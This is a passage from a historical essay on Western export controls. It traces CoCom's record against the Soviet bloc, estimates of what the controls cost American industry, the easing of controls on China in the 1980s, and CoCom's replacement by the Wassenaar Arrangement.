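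The task force wanted fewer restrictions on ordinary products. It recommended a drastically shorter CoCom list, quick approval for most sales, and less reliance on promises about peaceful use. Many of its members and advisers came from companies such as Texas Instruments, Boeing and Intel. These companies had an interest in selling products freely while keeping their manufacturing methods from competitors. They also knew better than most officials how hard those methods were to learn.

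Washington adopted only half of this advice. The Export Administration Act of 1979 called for controls on classes of "critical" technologies, and the Defense Department drew up a list of them. But the government also kept its controls on products. In March 1979 GAO still found the procedure for deciding what to control unwieldy and slow. Gustafson feared that the new approach would produce the most complex and costly control system the United States had ever had.

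The change was also hard to adopt in CoCom. Some members' laws let them control goods but not technical data, so they could not have enforced a system built mainly around know-how. The Bucy report recommended that the United States keep its most critical know-how at home and not depend on CoCom to protect it.

By 1985 the Pentagon had openly moved away from Bucy's position on products. It argued in a paper that equipment mattered as much as know-how, since the Soviets mostly asked for hardware, which they copied or put straight into their factories. The disagreement was smaller than it looked, because much of that hardware was machinery for making and testing chips, which Bucy's task force had also wanted to control. The Soviet copies of Intel's processor show that the task force underestimated reverse engineering, but they fit its narrower claim that a product seldom reveals its maker's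 current methods.

### What can be attributed to CoCom

Supercomputers provide the best evidence that outright denial worked. Weiss led the study behind Nixon's 1974 computer export rules. The study recommended banning exports of the largest machines, which were useful for designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes. In the early 1980s the Soviets were still trying to acquire machines like the American Cray-1. According to Weiss, Line X never obtained a supercomputer design, and Soviet engineers could not build a supercomputer without Western help. Sagdeev considered the lack of a domestic supercomputer the most striking sign of Soviet backwardness.

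The same study also found that the Soviet Union was short of both computers and the foreign currency to buy them, so American sales would have been small even under free trade. The Soviets would have spent their money on the most powerful machines. Controls on a few very large computers could therefore have a real military effect, while controls on ordinary ones mostly blocked sales the Soviets could not have afforded in large numbers.

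The controls probably delayed Soviet chip-making and made it more expensive. The Soviets eventually got much of the machinery they wanted, but had to maintain a worldwide smuggling network to do it. The milling machines from Toshiba fit the same pattern, since the Soviets could already make propellers but wanted to make better ones faster. According to the 1985 paper, Western technology shortened some weapons research projects by as much as five years, but the Soviets still took about as long as before to field a new weapon. They seem to have used what they acquired mainly to build more advanced weapons.

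Some of these effects came from American secrecy and American controls, which would have existed without CoCom. CoCom added the cooperation of other suppliers, which was essential for machinery. In 1979 the United States sold the Soviet Union $183 million worth of high-technology goods, about a tenth of the value of the advanced machinery and equipment that West Germany, France and Japan together sold it. An American embargo on chip-making machines would have had little effect if Japanese and West German firms had been free to sell their own.

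## What the controls cost Western industry

The controls did most of their commercial damage in trade between Western countries, which governments had no wish to stop. American firms also lost orders when allied firms sold the Soviet bloc machines that Washington would not let American firms sell, and this is the cost people usually have in mind when they complain about export controls.

Much of the evidence comes from *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, which a National Academies panel of experts published in January 1987. The report draws on a survey of American companies and on Commerce Department licence files that outsiders could not normally see. American firms made roughly $80 billion in foreign sales under licence in 1985, about 97 percent of it to Western countries.

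### How firms lost business

Delay was the most common complaint. The US Commerce Department reported that it took 27 days on average to process a licence, counting from the day it recorded the application. Companies reported 54 days, counting from the day they posted it. About 5 percent of cases took more than 100 days. Japan's trade ministry usually answered within two or three days when the goods were going to a non-communist country.

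One American company waited 910 days for permission to sell a $450,000 spectrometer to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe. The instrument needed a licence because it contained processors and disk drives that manufacturers in several countries made by the million. While the company waited, a German competitor sold several similar instruments to the bloc. Small firms' applications to export to Western destinations took 25 percent longer on average than those of large firms, and the government was two and a half times as likely to refuse them.

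Foreign customers could avoid these problems by buying elsewhere. American re-export controls gave European manufacturers a reason to design their products around Japanese or European parts. Of the 170 companies in the panel's survey, 52 percent said they had lost sales in the previous year mainly because of the controls, and 38 percent said existing customers had told them they would prefer suppliers outside the United States. These answers are only a rough guide, because few companies kept records of lost sales and customers rarely explained their decisions.

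The panel found firmer evidence in a change to the distribution license, which let an exporter ship repeatedly to approved foreign buyers. In May 1985 the Commerce Department began requiring those buyers to keep detailed records and accept American inspections. Over the next year, the companies surveyed lost or removed 32 percent of their approved buyers. The expense of the new rules, or a refusal to follow them, accounted for 40 percent of these departures. Most of the buyers kept purchasing under other licenses, so the immediate loss of business was small.

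In some industries, one lost order led to others. Airlines tend to stay with a manufacturer for decades, and by an industry rule of thumb, each aircraft sold leads to at least three more sales to the same customer. In 1991 the National Academies found that American aircraft makers suffered most from unpredictable foreign policy controls, because airlines feared losing their supply of spare parts. In computing, export controls were at most a secondary reason that American firms lost ground to foreign competitors.

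High-technology firms spent about 9 percent of their revenue on research, so losing foreign customers also left them with less money to develop their next products.

### The $9.3 billion estimate

The 1987 panel hired an economic consultant, William Finan, to estimate these costs. His *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls* put them at $9.3 billion for 1985. The figure mainly covers what American firms lost because U.S. rules were stricter than those of allied countries. Finan's baseline was a world in which every CoCom member ran the same control system.

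| Component | Billions of dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lost exports to Western countries | 5.9 | Trade data for one industry, extended to others |
| Lost exports to the Soviet bloc | 1.4 | An assumed American share of the market |
| Administrative costs | 0.5 | A survey of companies |
| Reduced research spending | 0.5 | The usual ratio of research to sales |
| Refused licences | 0.5 | The value of the refused sales |
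| Lost profits | 0.5 | The average profit rate of American firms' foreign affiliates |

The largest figure relies on data about analytic instruments, such as spectrometers. In April 1984 the Commerce Department freed about half the categories of these instruments from licensing, then restored controls on many of them eight months later. This gave researchers a rare chance to compare exports with and without the restrictions. After adjusting for exchange rates, prices and foreign industrial production, they found that exports rose about 7 percent above the expected level when the controls were lifted and fell 12 percent below it when they returned.

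Finan chose 10 percent, near the middle of that range, and applied it to all exports under individual licences to CoCom countries other than Canada. He used a higher rate for other Western countries, where he judged the controls more damaging. He then assumed that the controls had half as much effect on sales under bulk licences, and a tenth as much on sales that needed no individual approval. Each step depends on the initial 10 percent, so the estimated loss in Western trade would have been about $4.1 billion if he had used 7 percent, and about $7.1 billion if he had used 12 percent. Finan called the result an order-of-magnitude estimate.

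The figure for the Soviet bloc is weaker still. Western Europe and Japan sold the bloc about $16 billion of manufactured goods in 1985. Finan assumed that about $14.4 billion of this needed no licence, and that American firms could have won a tenth of that share under common rules. He thought they were losing these sales because spare parts, training and servicing often did need licences. When he counted only licensed goods, he put the loss at $0.1 billion.

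Finan estimated the 188,000 lost jobs by multiplying $7.3 billion in lost exports by 25,800 jobs per billion, without accounting for any work those people found elsewhere. He also added the lost exports to the research and profits that the same exports would have paid for, so he counted some of the money twice. But he left out several costs, including sales by foreign companies that stopped using American parts and exports that small firms never attempted.

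Richard Perle dismissed the panel's report as the work of "largely interested parties", according to the Los Angeles Times. The panel included executives from Hewlett-Packard and General Electric, but also a former defense secretary, Melvin Laird, and a former deputy director of the CIA, Bobby Inman. The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports* described the entire $9.3 billion as lost sales, which overstated them by $2 billion. The panel was more careful, publishing Finan's estimate as a frame of reference and saying that it had not based its recommendations on the estimate.

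### From lost sales to economic loss

A lost export costs the country less than it costs the exporter. If a company cannot sell a computer abroad, it can often sell it at home for less, and its engineers can make something else. In *Export Controls: Analysis of Economic Costs* (2000), Craig Elwell of the Congressional Research Service estimated that the national loss was between 5 and 35 percent of the value of the lost exports, and most likely 10 to 15 percent. Elwell took these percentages from studies of other trade policies, so they are approximate. Applying 10 to 15 percent to Finan's $7.3 billion gives a loss of about $0.7–1.1 billion a year. Slower innovation could add to this loss, but economists disagree about whether trade restrictions have a lasting effect on growth.

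The economist J. David Richardson estimated larger export losses in his 1993 book *Sizing Up U.S. Export Disincentives*. According to Elwell, Richardson put them at between $10 billion and $40 billion, most probably $21–27 billion. Richardson and Sundaram (2013) gave a somewhat lower range in *Sizing Up US Export Disincentives for a New Generation of National-Security Export Controls*, writing that controls had deterred $15–25 billion of high-technology exports in the early 1990s.

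The difference from Finan's $7.3 billion may arise partly because Finan measured the cost of being stricter than the allies, while a broader count of deterred exports could include sales that all the allies had agreed to give up. Even at the top of Richardson's most probable range, Elwell's fractions imply a national loss of only about $4 billion a year, in an economy that produced more than $7 trillion in 1995.

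Richardson and Sundaram also found that the burden shrank after the Cold War, from about 5 percent of American high-technology exports in the early 1990s to slightly over 1 percent in the mid-to-late 2000s. They suggest that American exporters had learned to shift their sales efforts to products and customers under looser controls. Their method, described in *Peers and Tiers and US High-Tech Export Controls*, builds on a gravity equation, a standard formula that predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them.

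### Why foreign availability seldom ended a control

Congress tried to remove controls that had no effect because controlled buyers could get comparable items from suppliers outside the controls, a situation known as foreign availability. From 1977 the law prohibited the president from restricting such items unless national security required it. To establish foreign availability, the Commerce Department had to show that the foreign product was of comparable quality, that the Soviet bloc could actually obtain it, that it was not of American origin, and that there was enough of it to meet the bloc's military needs.

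By July 1987 the department had begun 35 formal assessments and finished nine. According to GAO, only two of the nine ended a control, one on automatic saws for cutting silicon wafers and the other on a type of infrared detector. In three others the department decided existing rules did not require a licence, and in the remaining four it found no foreign availability. The nine assessments took 16 months on average, although the law and regulations provided for 90 days.

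Some of the delay came from the difficulty of finding out what foreign companies made and how much they could sell, which officials often did by collecting brochures and visiting trade fairs. The office that did this work had 19 staff in May 1987. GAO told Congress that companies had made very few requests to start the process.

The Defense Department was a larger obstacle. It often disputed findings that would end a control but had never opposed one that would keep a control in place. The law only required the Commerce Department to consult Defense, but Commerce officials were reluctant to publish a decision without Defense's agreement. The departments also disagreed about how to share evidence. Commerce offered to let Defense officials read it at Commerce's offices, but Defense said it lacked the staff for that and wanted copies.

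A positive finding also did not let American firms sell to the Soviet bloc at once, because the item was usually on CoCom's list. The United States dropped the licence requirement for sales of the wafer saws to Western countries in July 1986, but it took another eight months to get CoCom's approval and open sales to the East.

The rule had more effect in 1989, when Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher ended the controls on many personal computers. His department had found comparable machines from suppliers in 11 countries, and an official told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that factories in Hungary and Czechoslovakia were assembling them. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney publicly objected that the decision would give the Soviet military significant new capabilities. But according to Physics Today, the Soviet bloc had already obtained computers made in Taiwan, India, Brazil and China, none of which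 belonged to CoCom. Congress later limited CoCom's power to delay such decisions. Tech Monitor reports that American law required Washington to go ahead alone if the members had not agreed within four months.

### Who gained from the controls

American producers complained that firms in allied countries took the sales they had to refuse. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* argues that refusing a licence does not keep a product from the buyer and "merely denies the business to U.S. producers". The trade figures seem to support this. American sales of manufactured goods to the bloc were well under $1 billion in 1985, a small fraction of what Western Europe and Japan sold.

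Export controls explain only part of that difference. European firms were closer to their customers and had dealt with them for longer. Western Europe and Japan also bought more Soviet energy and raw materials, which gave Moscow the foreign currency to pay for their goods. The National Academies panel calculated that U.S. exports would have risen by $3–4 billion if the United States had held the same share of the bloc's imports as it did of world trade in manufactures, but it thought even this increase was unlikely.

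Europeans suspected Washington of using the controls to hold back foreign competitors, and the suspicion was reasonable in principle. *Export Controls: America's Other National Security Threat* (2020), by the economist Chad Bown, points out that a government can misuse export controls to shift income from one ally to another. Japanese firms had similar grounds for suspicion, since the re-export rules applied to them too.

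The system often hurt American firms, which is evidence against the claim that Washington designed all of it for commercial advantage. American firms needed licences for 27 categories of dual-use goods that CoCom did not control, and the re-export rules drove away their customers. In 1991 the National Academies concluded that almost all of the economic harm to the United States came from such unilateral rules. American officials may still have sought commercial advantage in some cases, but they seem to have hurt their own exporters more often than they helped them.

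Companies on both sides of the Atlantic also came to doubt that the United States was a reliable supplier, especially after the gas pipeline sanctions of 1982. Nollen interviewed business people and officials in Europe and the United States about the pipeline dispute for *Business Costs and Business Policy for Export Controls* (1987), and found that the measurable costs to American companies were much higher than the government's estimates.

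### Lost sales against military spending

The Pentagon's main defence of the controls was that they saved more in military spending than they cost in trade. In February 1985 it published the only major attempt to measure that saving. Its experts reviewed about 2,000 export applications, most of which the government had refused in 1983 and 1984, and picked out 79 that involved important military technology. They estimated that approving these sales would have saved the Soviet Union $6.6–13.3 billion. The study also produced the Pentagon's figure of $7.3–14.6 billion in extra Western defence spending.

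The totals for Western and Soviet savings both cover 13 years and are nearly equal. The Los Angeles Times had compared the Western total with a single year of Soviet savings, which makes it look as if the Pentagon multiplied the Soviet figure by almost 15. The Western saving comes to about $0.6–1.1 billion a year.

That is far below Finan's $9.3 billion, but the comparison is unfair to the Pentagon because most of Finan's total is lost sales. With the fractions Elwell considers most likely, the national loss from those sales was also about $0.7–1.1 billion a year, plus $0.5 billion in administrative costs. If the Pentagon's figures are right, the costs and savings were similar in size.

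There is good reason to doubt the Pentagon's claims, because it did not check whether the Soviets could get the same technology elsewhere or could have made use of it, and it refused to give the panel its supporting data. It also claimed that Soviet acquisitions might be costing the West $20–50 billion a year, but the panel found nothing in the study's text to support this.

The savings and the costs came from different controls. The Pentagon's 79 cases were sales of advanced technology, mostly direct to the Soviet bloc. Finan valued all the licences the government refused in 1985 at only $0.5 billion, so refusing the most dangerous sales cost little. The largest losses came from requiring licences for ordinary goods sold to friendly countries. About 94 percent of licensed trade fell below Finan's threshold for high military importance.

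Controls on Western trade had some military value that the Pentagon's study left out, since smugglers often bought their goods in Western countries. But licensing officers spent about as long on minor items as on important ones, and an American customs officer stationed abroad told the panel that "we spend most of our time chasing after PCs". The Pentagon's argument works well for a short list of advanced goods but poorly for the much longer list that the United States enforced.

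### What current controls cost suppliers

Economists at the Federal Reserve have studied the cost of more recent American controls on China. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) examines what happened to American suppliers when the Commerce Department put their Chinese customers on its restricted lists. Firms need a licence to supply certain goods to foreign buyers on the best known of these, the Entity List.

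The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 percent more than movements in the wider market would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the affected suppliers together lost $130 billion. This total cannot be compared directly with Finan's $9.3 billion, which covers a single year, because a company's market value reflects the profits that investors expect over its whole future. The $130 billion is therefore a forecast, though one that investors backed with money.

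The companies' accounts are better evidence of past losses. Crosignani and colleagues compared affected suppliers with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China. Revenue, profitability and employment fell at the affected suppliers, but their capital spending did not change significantly. Over the next three years, these suppliers found no replacement customers in the United States or in friendly countries. They also became 50 to 75 percent more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, probably for fear that those customers would resell the goods.

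These accounts end in 2022, when the United States introduced its broad restrictions on AI chips. The measured losses therefore come mostly from earlier action against particular companies, such as the telecommunications company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. They do not cover what the AI chip controls have cost since then.

Later work by some of the same economists makes the $130 billion loss look less permanent. In *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli trace the losses to American mutual funds, which sold shares in the affected suppliers and in other firms that exported to China. They also report that the suppliers' share prices later recovered. The recovery suggests that part of the original fall came from investors' reluctance to hold the shares rather than from lost future profits.

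Some of the lost business went to competitors. The restricted Chinese companies found new suppliers in China and bought more from foreign suppliers that the American rules did not cover. ASML, for instance, sold more lithography machines to restricted Chinese companies before the Dutch government limited its exports. American firms had similarly lost orders to European competitors during the Cold War.

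Chip companies predict much greater harm. Jensen Huang and the chairman of SK Hynix have warned about losing the Chinese market, but their warnings are forecasts. The Federal Reserve economists found that Chinese buyers looked for substitutes, but three years of data cannot show whether they would return if the United States lifted the controls.

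## Why the allies relaxed controls on China in the 1980s

CoCom treated China more strictly than the Soviet Union in the early 1950s and more leniently in the 1980s. Both countries stayed on its list of proscribed destinations, as the House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC* notes, and the Industrial List applied to both. CoCom relaxed its controls by letting members sell China more advanced products than before without unanimous consent.

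### The end of the stricter rules

After ending the China differential in 1957, CoCom's members created a second, smaller one in the late 1960s. According to Gong, they made it easier to license 42 items for the Soviet Union but not for China, because they wanted to hinder Chinese nuclear tests.

By the 1980s, Moscow and Beijing were enemies. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Transfer to China* (1987) explains that the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and border clashes the following year convinced Chinese leaders that the Soviet Union was a greater danger to them than the United States. They began seeking better relations with Washington. In April 1971 President Nixon ended the total American embargo by allowing sales of non-strategic goods, and in February 1972 he visited China.

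In January 1972 CoCom's members abolished the China Committee, as Japan had proposed. By March 1975 they had ended the differential for 41 of the 42 items, leaving only computers. Washington had a commercial reason to agree. The State Department observed in 1972 that the differential hurt American firms most, because they led in the products it covered, such as computers and aircraft electronics.

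For most of the 1970s, the United States aimed to treat the Soviet Union and China equally. In December 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told Chinese Vice Premier Deng Xiaoping that neither country could buy an American computer capable of ten million operations per second.

### Britain's jet engines

Britain was willing to go further and sell China the Rolls-Royce Spey, a jet engine for military aircraft, although CoCom's rules did not allow it. Edward Heath raised the sale with Nixon. In *Memorandum From the President's National Security Adviser (Kissinger) to President Nixon*, Kissinger recommended that American and British experts try to agree on a position on selling the engine, with or without the afterburner that gives a fighter extra thrust. His aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt advised that the American delegation in Paris express no more than "low key opposition", according to a memo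 published by the Office of the Historian.

Britain concluded the deal in December 1975 without CoCom's approval. Several members, including the United States, had raised reservations, but Kissinger had privately assured the British that Washington would acquiesce. The engine helped China less than the deal's critics feared, because the Chinese factory never succeeded in putting it into regular production.

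British officials regarded the Spey jet engine as an exception. *Relations between China and Hong Kong 1978* (1978), a Foreign and Commonwealth Office file, predicted that Washington would almost certainly oppose advanced weapons that increased China's offensive or long-range capacity. It also predicted that the Americans would distinguish these from "defensive" weapons and from industrial equipment related to defence. The British thought that most other CoCom members, with the possible exception of Japan, would not object to military sales, and that France would encourage such sales to ease the way for its own.

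### Favouring China over Moscow

The United States established full diplomatic relations with China in January 1979. The following month, the State Department approved a new policy on allied sales to China. Allies were to bring sensitive cases to Washington privately, at the highest political level, and avoid discussing any special arrangement for China in CoCom or NATO. The United States still officially treated China and the Soviet Union alike.

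It gave up that position over the rest of the year. In August Vice President Walter Mondale told Chinese leaders that Washington would ease controls on several advanced technologies. In October the Defense Department told its reviewers to consider how a sale would affect the military balance. They could now approve a computer for China and refuse the same machine to the Soviet Union, because the United States no longer considered the two countries equally threatening.

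Some allies were ready for this change. Belgium had already suggested informally that CoCom should favour China. Japan, however, complained that the United States and Britain were putting their diplomatic goals ahead of CoCom's procedures.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made it easier for the allies to agree to relax controls on China. In March 1980, two months after asking the allies to stop approving exceptions for the Soviet Union, the Carter administration proposed that CoCom treat requests to export to China more favourably. Norway and the Netherlands quickly endorsed the idea. France supported it too, but also asked the United States to release three French sales to China that it had been holding up. Japan wanted careful safeguards. Denmark, Portugal and the Netherlands insisted that no other country should get the same treatment.

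The members had therefore accepted a general principle without settling how advanced the exports could be. Washington began to settle this in its own regulations. In April 1980 the Commerce Department moved China out of the licensing group it had shared with the Soviet bloc and into a separate one, Group P. In 1981 the Reagan administration decided to look favourably on exports to China at twice the technical level it allowed for the Soviet Union. The Office of Technology Assessment found this "two times" rule "less than clear", because a complex machine has many technical measures that officials could double.

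Negotiations over particular products were slow. In May 1982, after two years of talks, the United States and Japan agreed to each allow the export of one large computer to China, the IBM 3033 and the Hitachi M-180. Gong describes both as sophisticated enough to help with nuclear development.

### The green line

In 1983 the Commerce Department moved China again, into Group V, whose other members included Britain, France, India and Yugoslavia. The change was partly symbolic, because China was the only country in the group whose purchases remained subject to national security controls and CoCom review.

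The more practical change was a system of zones. Products in the "green zone" fell below set performance limits, and the Commerce Department could normally approve them alone. More advanced products went to other departments for review. Officials were likely to refuse anything that would greatly help China with nuclear weapons, electronic warfare, anti-submarine warfare, intelligence gathering or the projection of military power.

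At first the green zone was an American arrangement covering seven categories of goods, and sales that needed CoCom's approval still had to go to Paris. Foreign exporters complained that Washington had eased its own rules before the other members agreed. In late 1985 CoCom adopted its own green line, below which member governments could approve sales at their national discretion. It covered 27 categories, including computers, lasers, robots and equipment for making and testing chips. In return, the Chinese government certified who the buyers were, which helped reassure the allies that their technology would not end up in the Soviet bloc.

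Spectrum analysers show how a performance limit worked. These instruments break a complicated signal into its component frequencies. Manufacturers use them to test machinery and electronic equipment such as disk drives, but a navy can use fast ones to identify a submarine from the sounds of its machinery. The relevant limit concerned how quickly an analyser could calculate 512 frequency lines:

| Time to calculate 512 lines | Treatment of a sale to China |
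|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds or more | Green zone: approval likely, without CoCom review |
| Between 4 and 50 milliseconds | Case-by-case review by the Defense Department and CoCom |
| Less than 4 milliseconds | Beyond anything the Commerce Department had got approved |

Hewlett-Packard's model 3561A took about 170 milliseconds and was well inside the green zone. The 3562A could calculate 2,048 lines in 50 milliseconds, or 512 in about 12.5, so it needed a full review. Even this simple limit caused confusion, and the Commerce Department had recently handled applications for the 3561A as if it were outside the green zone.

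The limits made it easier for governments to agree, because they didn't have to persuade each other to see China the same way. The United States could accept a higher limit because it wanted a stronger China on the Soviet Union's eastern border, and a West European government could accept the same limit because its manufacturers wanted the sale.

The American rules for trade with allies looked odd compared with the green line. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Export Policy and National Security* estimates that about 70 percent of American sales under export controls in 1985 involved technology below an earlier version of the line, meaning technology that the United States readily sold to communist China.

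### Too many requests

CoCom also needed the green line because requests to sell to China had overwhelmed its procedures. Applications to the US government for exports to China rose from 4,300 in 1983 to 10,200 in 1985. In January 1986 China accounted for about nine in ten of the American cases waiting for a decision in Paris, though its share of all members' cases may have been different.

The value of the licences rose even faster, from $374 million in 1980 to almost $5.5 billion in 1985, but this exaggerates the growth in trade. American exports of all kinds to China came to only $3.9 billion in 1985. Several firms might apply for licences while competing for the same contract, and some buyers lost interest or ran short of foreign currency. Computers made up about 80 percent of the value of American licences for China in 1986.

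At first the new rules eased CoCom's workload somewhat. The United States sent it 237 Chinese cases in January 1986 and only 64 in August. But the products that buyers wanted kept getting faster and exceeding the performance limits, so the queue grew again. By April 1987 China made up three-quarters of the 250 American cases pending. CoCom's average time for a Chinese case fell from 77 days to 56 in the first half of 1986, then rose to 81 in early 1987.

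Much of the delay in licensing exports to China was in Washington. In early 1987 American officials took more than 175 days on average to process Chinese cases that needed review outside the Commerce Department, while other CoCom governments could usually decide on sophisticated dual-use exports within a few weeks. Exporters everywhere suspected foreign competitors of getting around the rules, but the Office of Technology Assessment found little hard evidence that other governments were helping them.

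### Arguments over a stronger China

*Trading with the enemy* (Meijer, 2016) presents American policy towards China as a balance between national security and economic interests. In the 1980s, supporters of looser controls could appeal to both. China shared some intelligence with the United States and tied down a large part of the Soviet army, which kept about 40 divisions along the Chinese border. American firms also wanted a larger share of a market where Japan sold twice as much as they did.

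Supporters also argued that technology would strengthen the leaders around Deng who favoured economic reform and openness to the West. If modernization failed, China might turn back to Moscow, which demanded less hard currency and accepted lower-quality goods. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted much of this argument but warned that outsiders had limited influence. China's growth depended mainly on its own policies, and economic reform was already straining the political system.

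The counterweight argument explains the decisions of 1979 and 1980 better than those that followed. From 1982 China described its foreign policy as independent and equidistant between the superpowers, partly because it resented American arms sales to Taiwan. In 1985 it signed a five-year, $14 billion trade agreement with the Soviet Union. Yet the move to Group V and the green line came after China had begun to distance itself from Washington. Commercial pressure and CoCom's backlog probably mattered more by then, although China still regarded the Soviet Union as its main threat.

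Opponents pointed out that China was a communist state with an unpredictable political system, and that nobody knew who would succeed Deng. Some expected China to become an industrial competitor like Japan, but much larger. Its neighbours worried about its growing influence, even those that shared its hostility to Soviet-backed Vietnam.

The most specific danger was to Taiwan. The Office of Technology Assessment considered what would happen if CoCom let China buy somewhat faster spectrum analysers. American submarines and the newest Soviet ones were too quiet for the change to matter. China might be able to detect older Soviet submarines, which would complicate Moscow's plans. But Taiwan also had several old submarines, and better Chinese equipment could endanger them if Beijing tried to take the island by force. The choice of limit therefore depended on each government's political judgment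 about which of these possibilities mattered most.

The office still judged that the current policy posed only a moderate direct risk to the United States. Chinese factories had trouble absorbing advanced technology, as the Spey engine had shown, and had rarely succeeded in copying foreign products. The office expected the risk to grow with China's technical ability, and it treated supercomputers as an exception because they could help China improve missile accuracy and design nuclear weapons. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 1987. The office also recognized in the same study that American and Chinese interests might diverge again, so its judgment did not depend on China always being friendly.

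Besides dual-use goods, the United States sold China some military equipment. In 1986 it approved a plan to supply 55 sets of electronics, at about $10 million each, to modernize the Chinese F-8 fighter. It presented such sales as a way to help China defend itself against the Soviet Union. The two countries made few deals, partly because China had little money for weapons and preferred to learn how to make them.

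### After Tiananmen

On 3 and 4 June 1989, Chinese troops killed hundreds of people, possibly many more, while suppressing pro-democracy protests in Beijing. On 5 June, President George H. W. Bush suspended American arms sales to China and visits between the two countries' militaries. European Community leaders agreed to an arms embargo later that month. Work on the F-8 stopped, and China cancelled the project in 1990.

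The United States also opposed any further easing of CoCom's rules for China. In February 1990 Congress directed the president to seek the other members' agreement to suspend such easing, including higher performance limits and bulk licences covering repeated sales. The Commerce Department had proposed bulk licences for China only three years earlier. The same law suspended export licences for weapons, police equipment and satellites, though the president could make exceptions in the national interest.

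The green line of 1985 and most civilian trade survived the Tiananmen killings of 1989. Computers and measuring instruments sold to China were no more useful in a war than before, even though Western governments now saw China's rulers differently. Arms sales were also easier to stop than civilian trade because they implied political support for the Chinese army, which had carried out the killings.

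Under the unanimity rule, the United States could freeze the limits by itself but could not lower them without the other members' agreement. The Office of Technology Assessment had anticipated a similar difficulty in 1987, when it considered whether CoCom should stop reviewing exports to China. Ending the reviews would have shown that the West fully accepted China as a trading partner, but the members would have found it awkward to restore them if China's policies changed. Because the members had instead raised the limits and kept China on the list, they still had a procedure for refusing the most advanced sales in 1989.

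## From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom lost most of its purpose between 1989 and 1991, when communist governments fell across Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union broke up. Its members now wanted reform to succeed in the countries they had embargoed. In *Transfer of technology to countries of Central and Eastern Europe*, a report for the Council of Europe, Klejdzinski (1990) argued that these countries needed advanced technology to modernize their industries and that CoCom's rules, though relaxed by then, were still an obstacle.

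### How CoCom ended

CoCom's members first tried to keep the committee and shorten its list. A British Foreign Office official told visitors from the National Academies that CoCom would lose credibility with British business unless it identified the technologies it both should and could control. The official thought trimming the existing lists was too cumbersome and wanted a short "core list" built from "the bottom up".

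In 1990 CoCom's members decided to rebuild the Industrial List from scratch, and a core list replaced it in 1991. Starting from scratch reversed the effect of the unanimity rule, because an item would now stay off the list unless every member agreed to add it.

A National Academies panel proposed a further change, under which members would presume approval of a sale whenever they could verify how the buyer would use the goods. Refusals would then replace sales as the exception.

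In June 1992 senior officials from CoCom's member states set up a cooperation forum with countries undergoing major reform. According to a British file summarized in NonPro Archive's *Page 156 from FCO 177-654* (2023), the reforming countries would adopt their own export controls, and CoCom would relax its controls on them in return. Britain wanted to begin with modest changes in procedure and move on to larger ones. As a country built effective controls and made progress on democracy and arms agreements, CoCom might eventually stop treating it as a target.

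If this bargain worked, CoCom would have no targets left in Europe. On 16 November 1993, all 17 members met in The Hague and agreed to replace CoCom with a new arrangement. They confirmed the decision the following March in Wassenaar, a suburb of The Hague, and CoCom ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. The members said its "East-West focus" no longer suited the times, but their decision also ended their joint review of advanced technology sales to China.

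### Old lists without a committee

CoCom's replacement was not ready, so for the next 31 months governments kept basing their national controls on CoCom's lists. Exporters still needed licences, but no government had to ask the others before approving a sale.

According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's official history, Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland, which had cooperated with CoCom from outside, joined the negotiations as full participants. Three working groups dealt with the rules, the lists and the administration. In January 1995 a British minister, Douglas Hogg, told Parliament that the 23 governments had recently met again and reaffirmed their commitment to finish the negotiations as soon as possible (Hansard, 1995). Hogg wanted controls "linked to identifiable threats" that would not burden legitimate trade.

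Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia joined the talks in September 1995. In December the 28 governments agreed to establish the Wassenaar Arrangement. Their first plenary meeting, in April 1996, stopped without consensus. It resumed in July with 33 countries, which approved the founding document, the Initial Elements. The new lists took effect on 1 November 1996.

### The two regimes compared

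The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) contains the Initial Elements and later amendments. The table compares those rules with CoCom's practice.

| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep strategic goods from communist states | Prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and related technology |
| Target | Named countries | No state or group of states |
| Members | 17 allies at the end | 33 countries at the start and 42 by 2025, including Russia |
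| Changes to the lists | Unanimity | Consensus |
| Individual sales | Any member could block the most sensitive ones | Each government decides alone |
| Refused licences | No separate system, since members refused exceptions together in committee | Governments notify one another of refusals |
| Secrecy | Unpublished list and little publicity | Published lists and rules, but confidential exchanges about sales |
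| Enforcement | National | National |

Like CoCom, Wassenaar does not rest on a treaty. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, describes the decisions of Wassenaar and similar regimes as politically but not legally binding.

The greatest difference is that, under the Initial Elements, the decision to approve or refuse an individual transfer is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". Members must require a licence for everything on the common lists, but they do not have to refuse anyone a licence.

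A footnote to the Initial Elements qualifies even the duty to control listed goods. In it, Russia and Ukraine described the list as a reference to help governments select goods for control. The footnote also named France until 2009, when France asked the other members to remove its name.

Wassenaar divides dual-use goods into three tiers, which determine how much governments must tell one another about a sale. The basic list covers all of the goods, the Sensitive List covers a subset of them, and the Very Sensitive List covers a smaller subset that includes stealth materials and submarine-detection equipment.

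### One sale under each regime

Suppose a Chinese shipyard wants to buy an advanced machine tool. Germany refuses a German manufacturer an export licence, so the shipyard turns to an Italian firm that makes the same machine.

In 1986, Italy would have had to bring the sale to CoCom's committee if the machine was too advanced for the simplified procedures. Germany could then have blocked the exception by objecting. Italy could still have gone ahead by claiming a national interest, but it would have been openly defying its allies' decision.

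Now suppose the same thing happens under Wassenaar, and the machine is on the Sensitive List:

1. Germany refuses the licence on 1 March 2010. It must notify the other members by 30 April, and the notice should normally identify the machine, the buyer, the stated use and the reason for the refusal.
2. The Italian firm applies to its own government. Italian officials can read the German notice and ask Germany for more information, but the refusal does not bind them.
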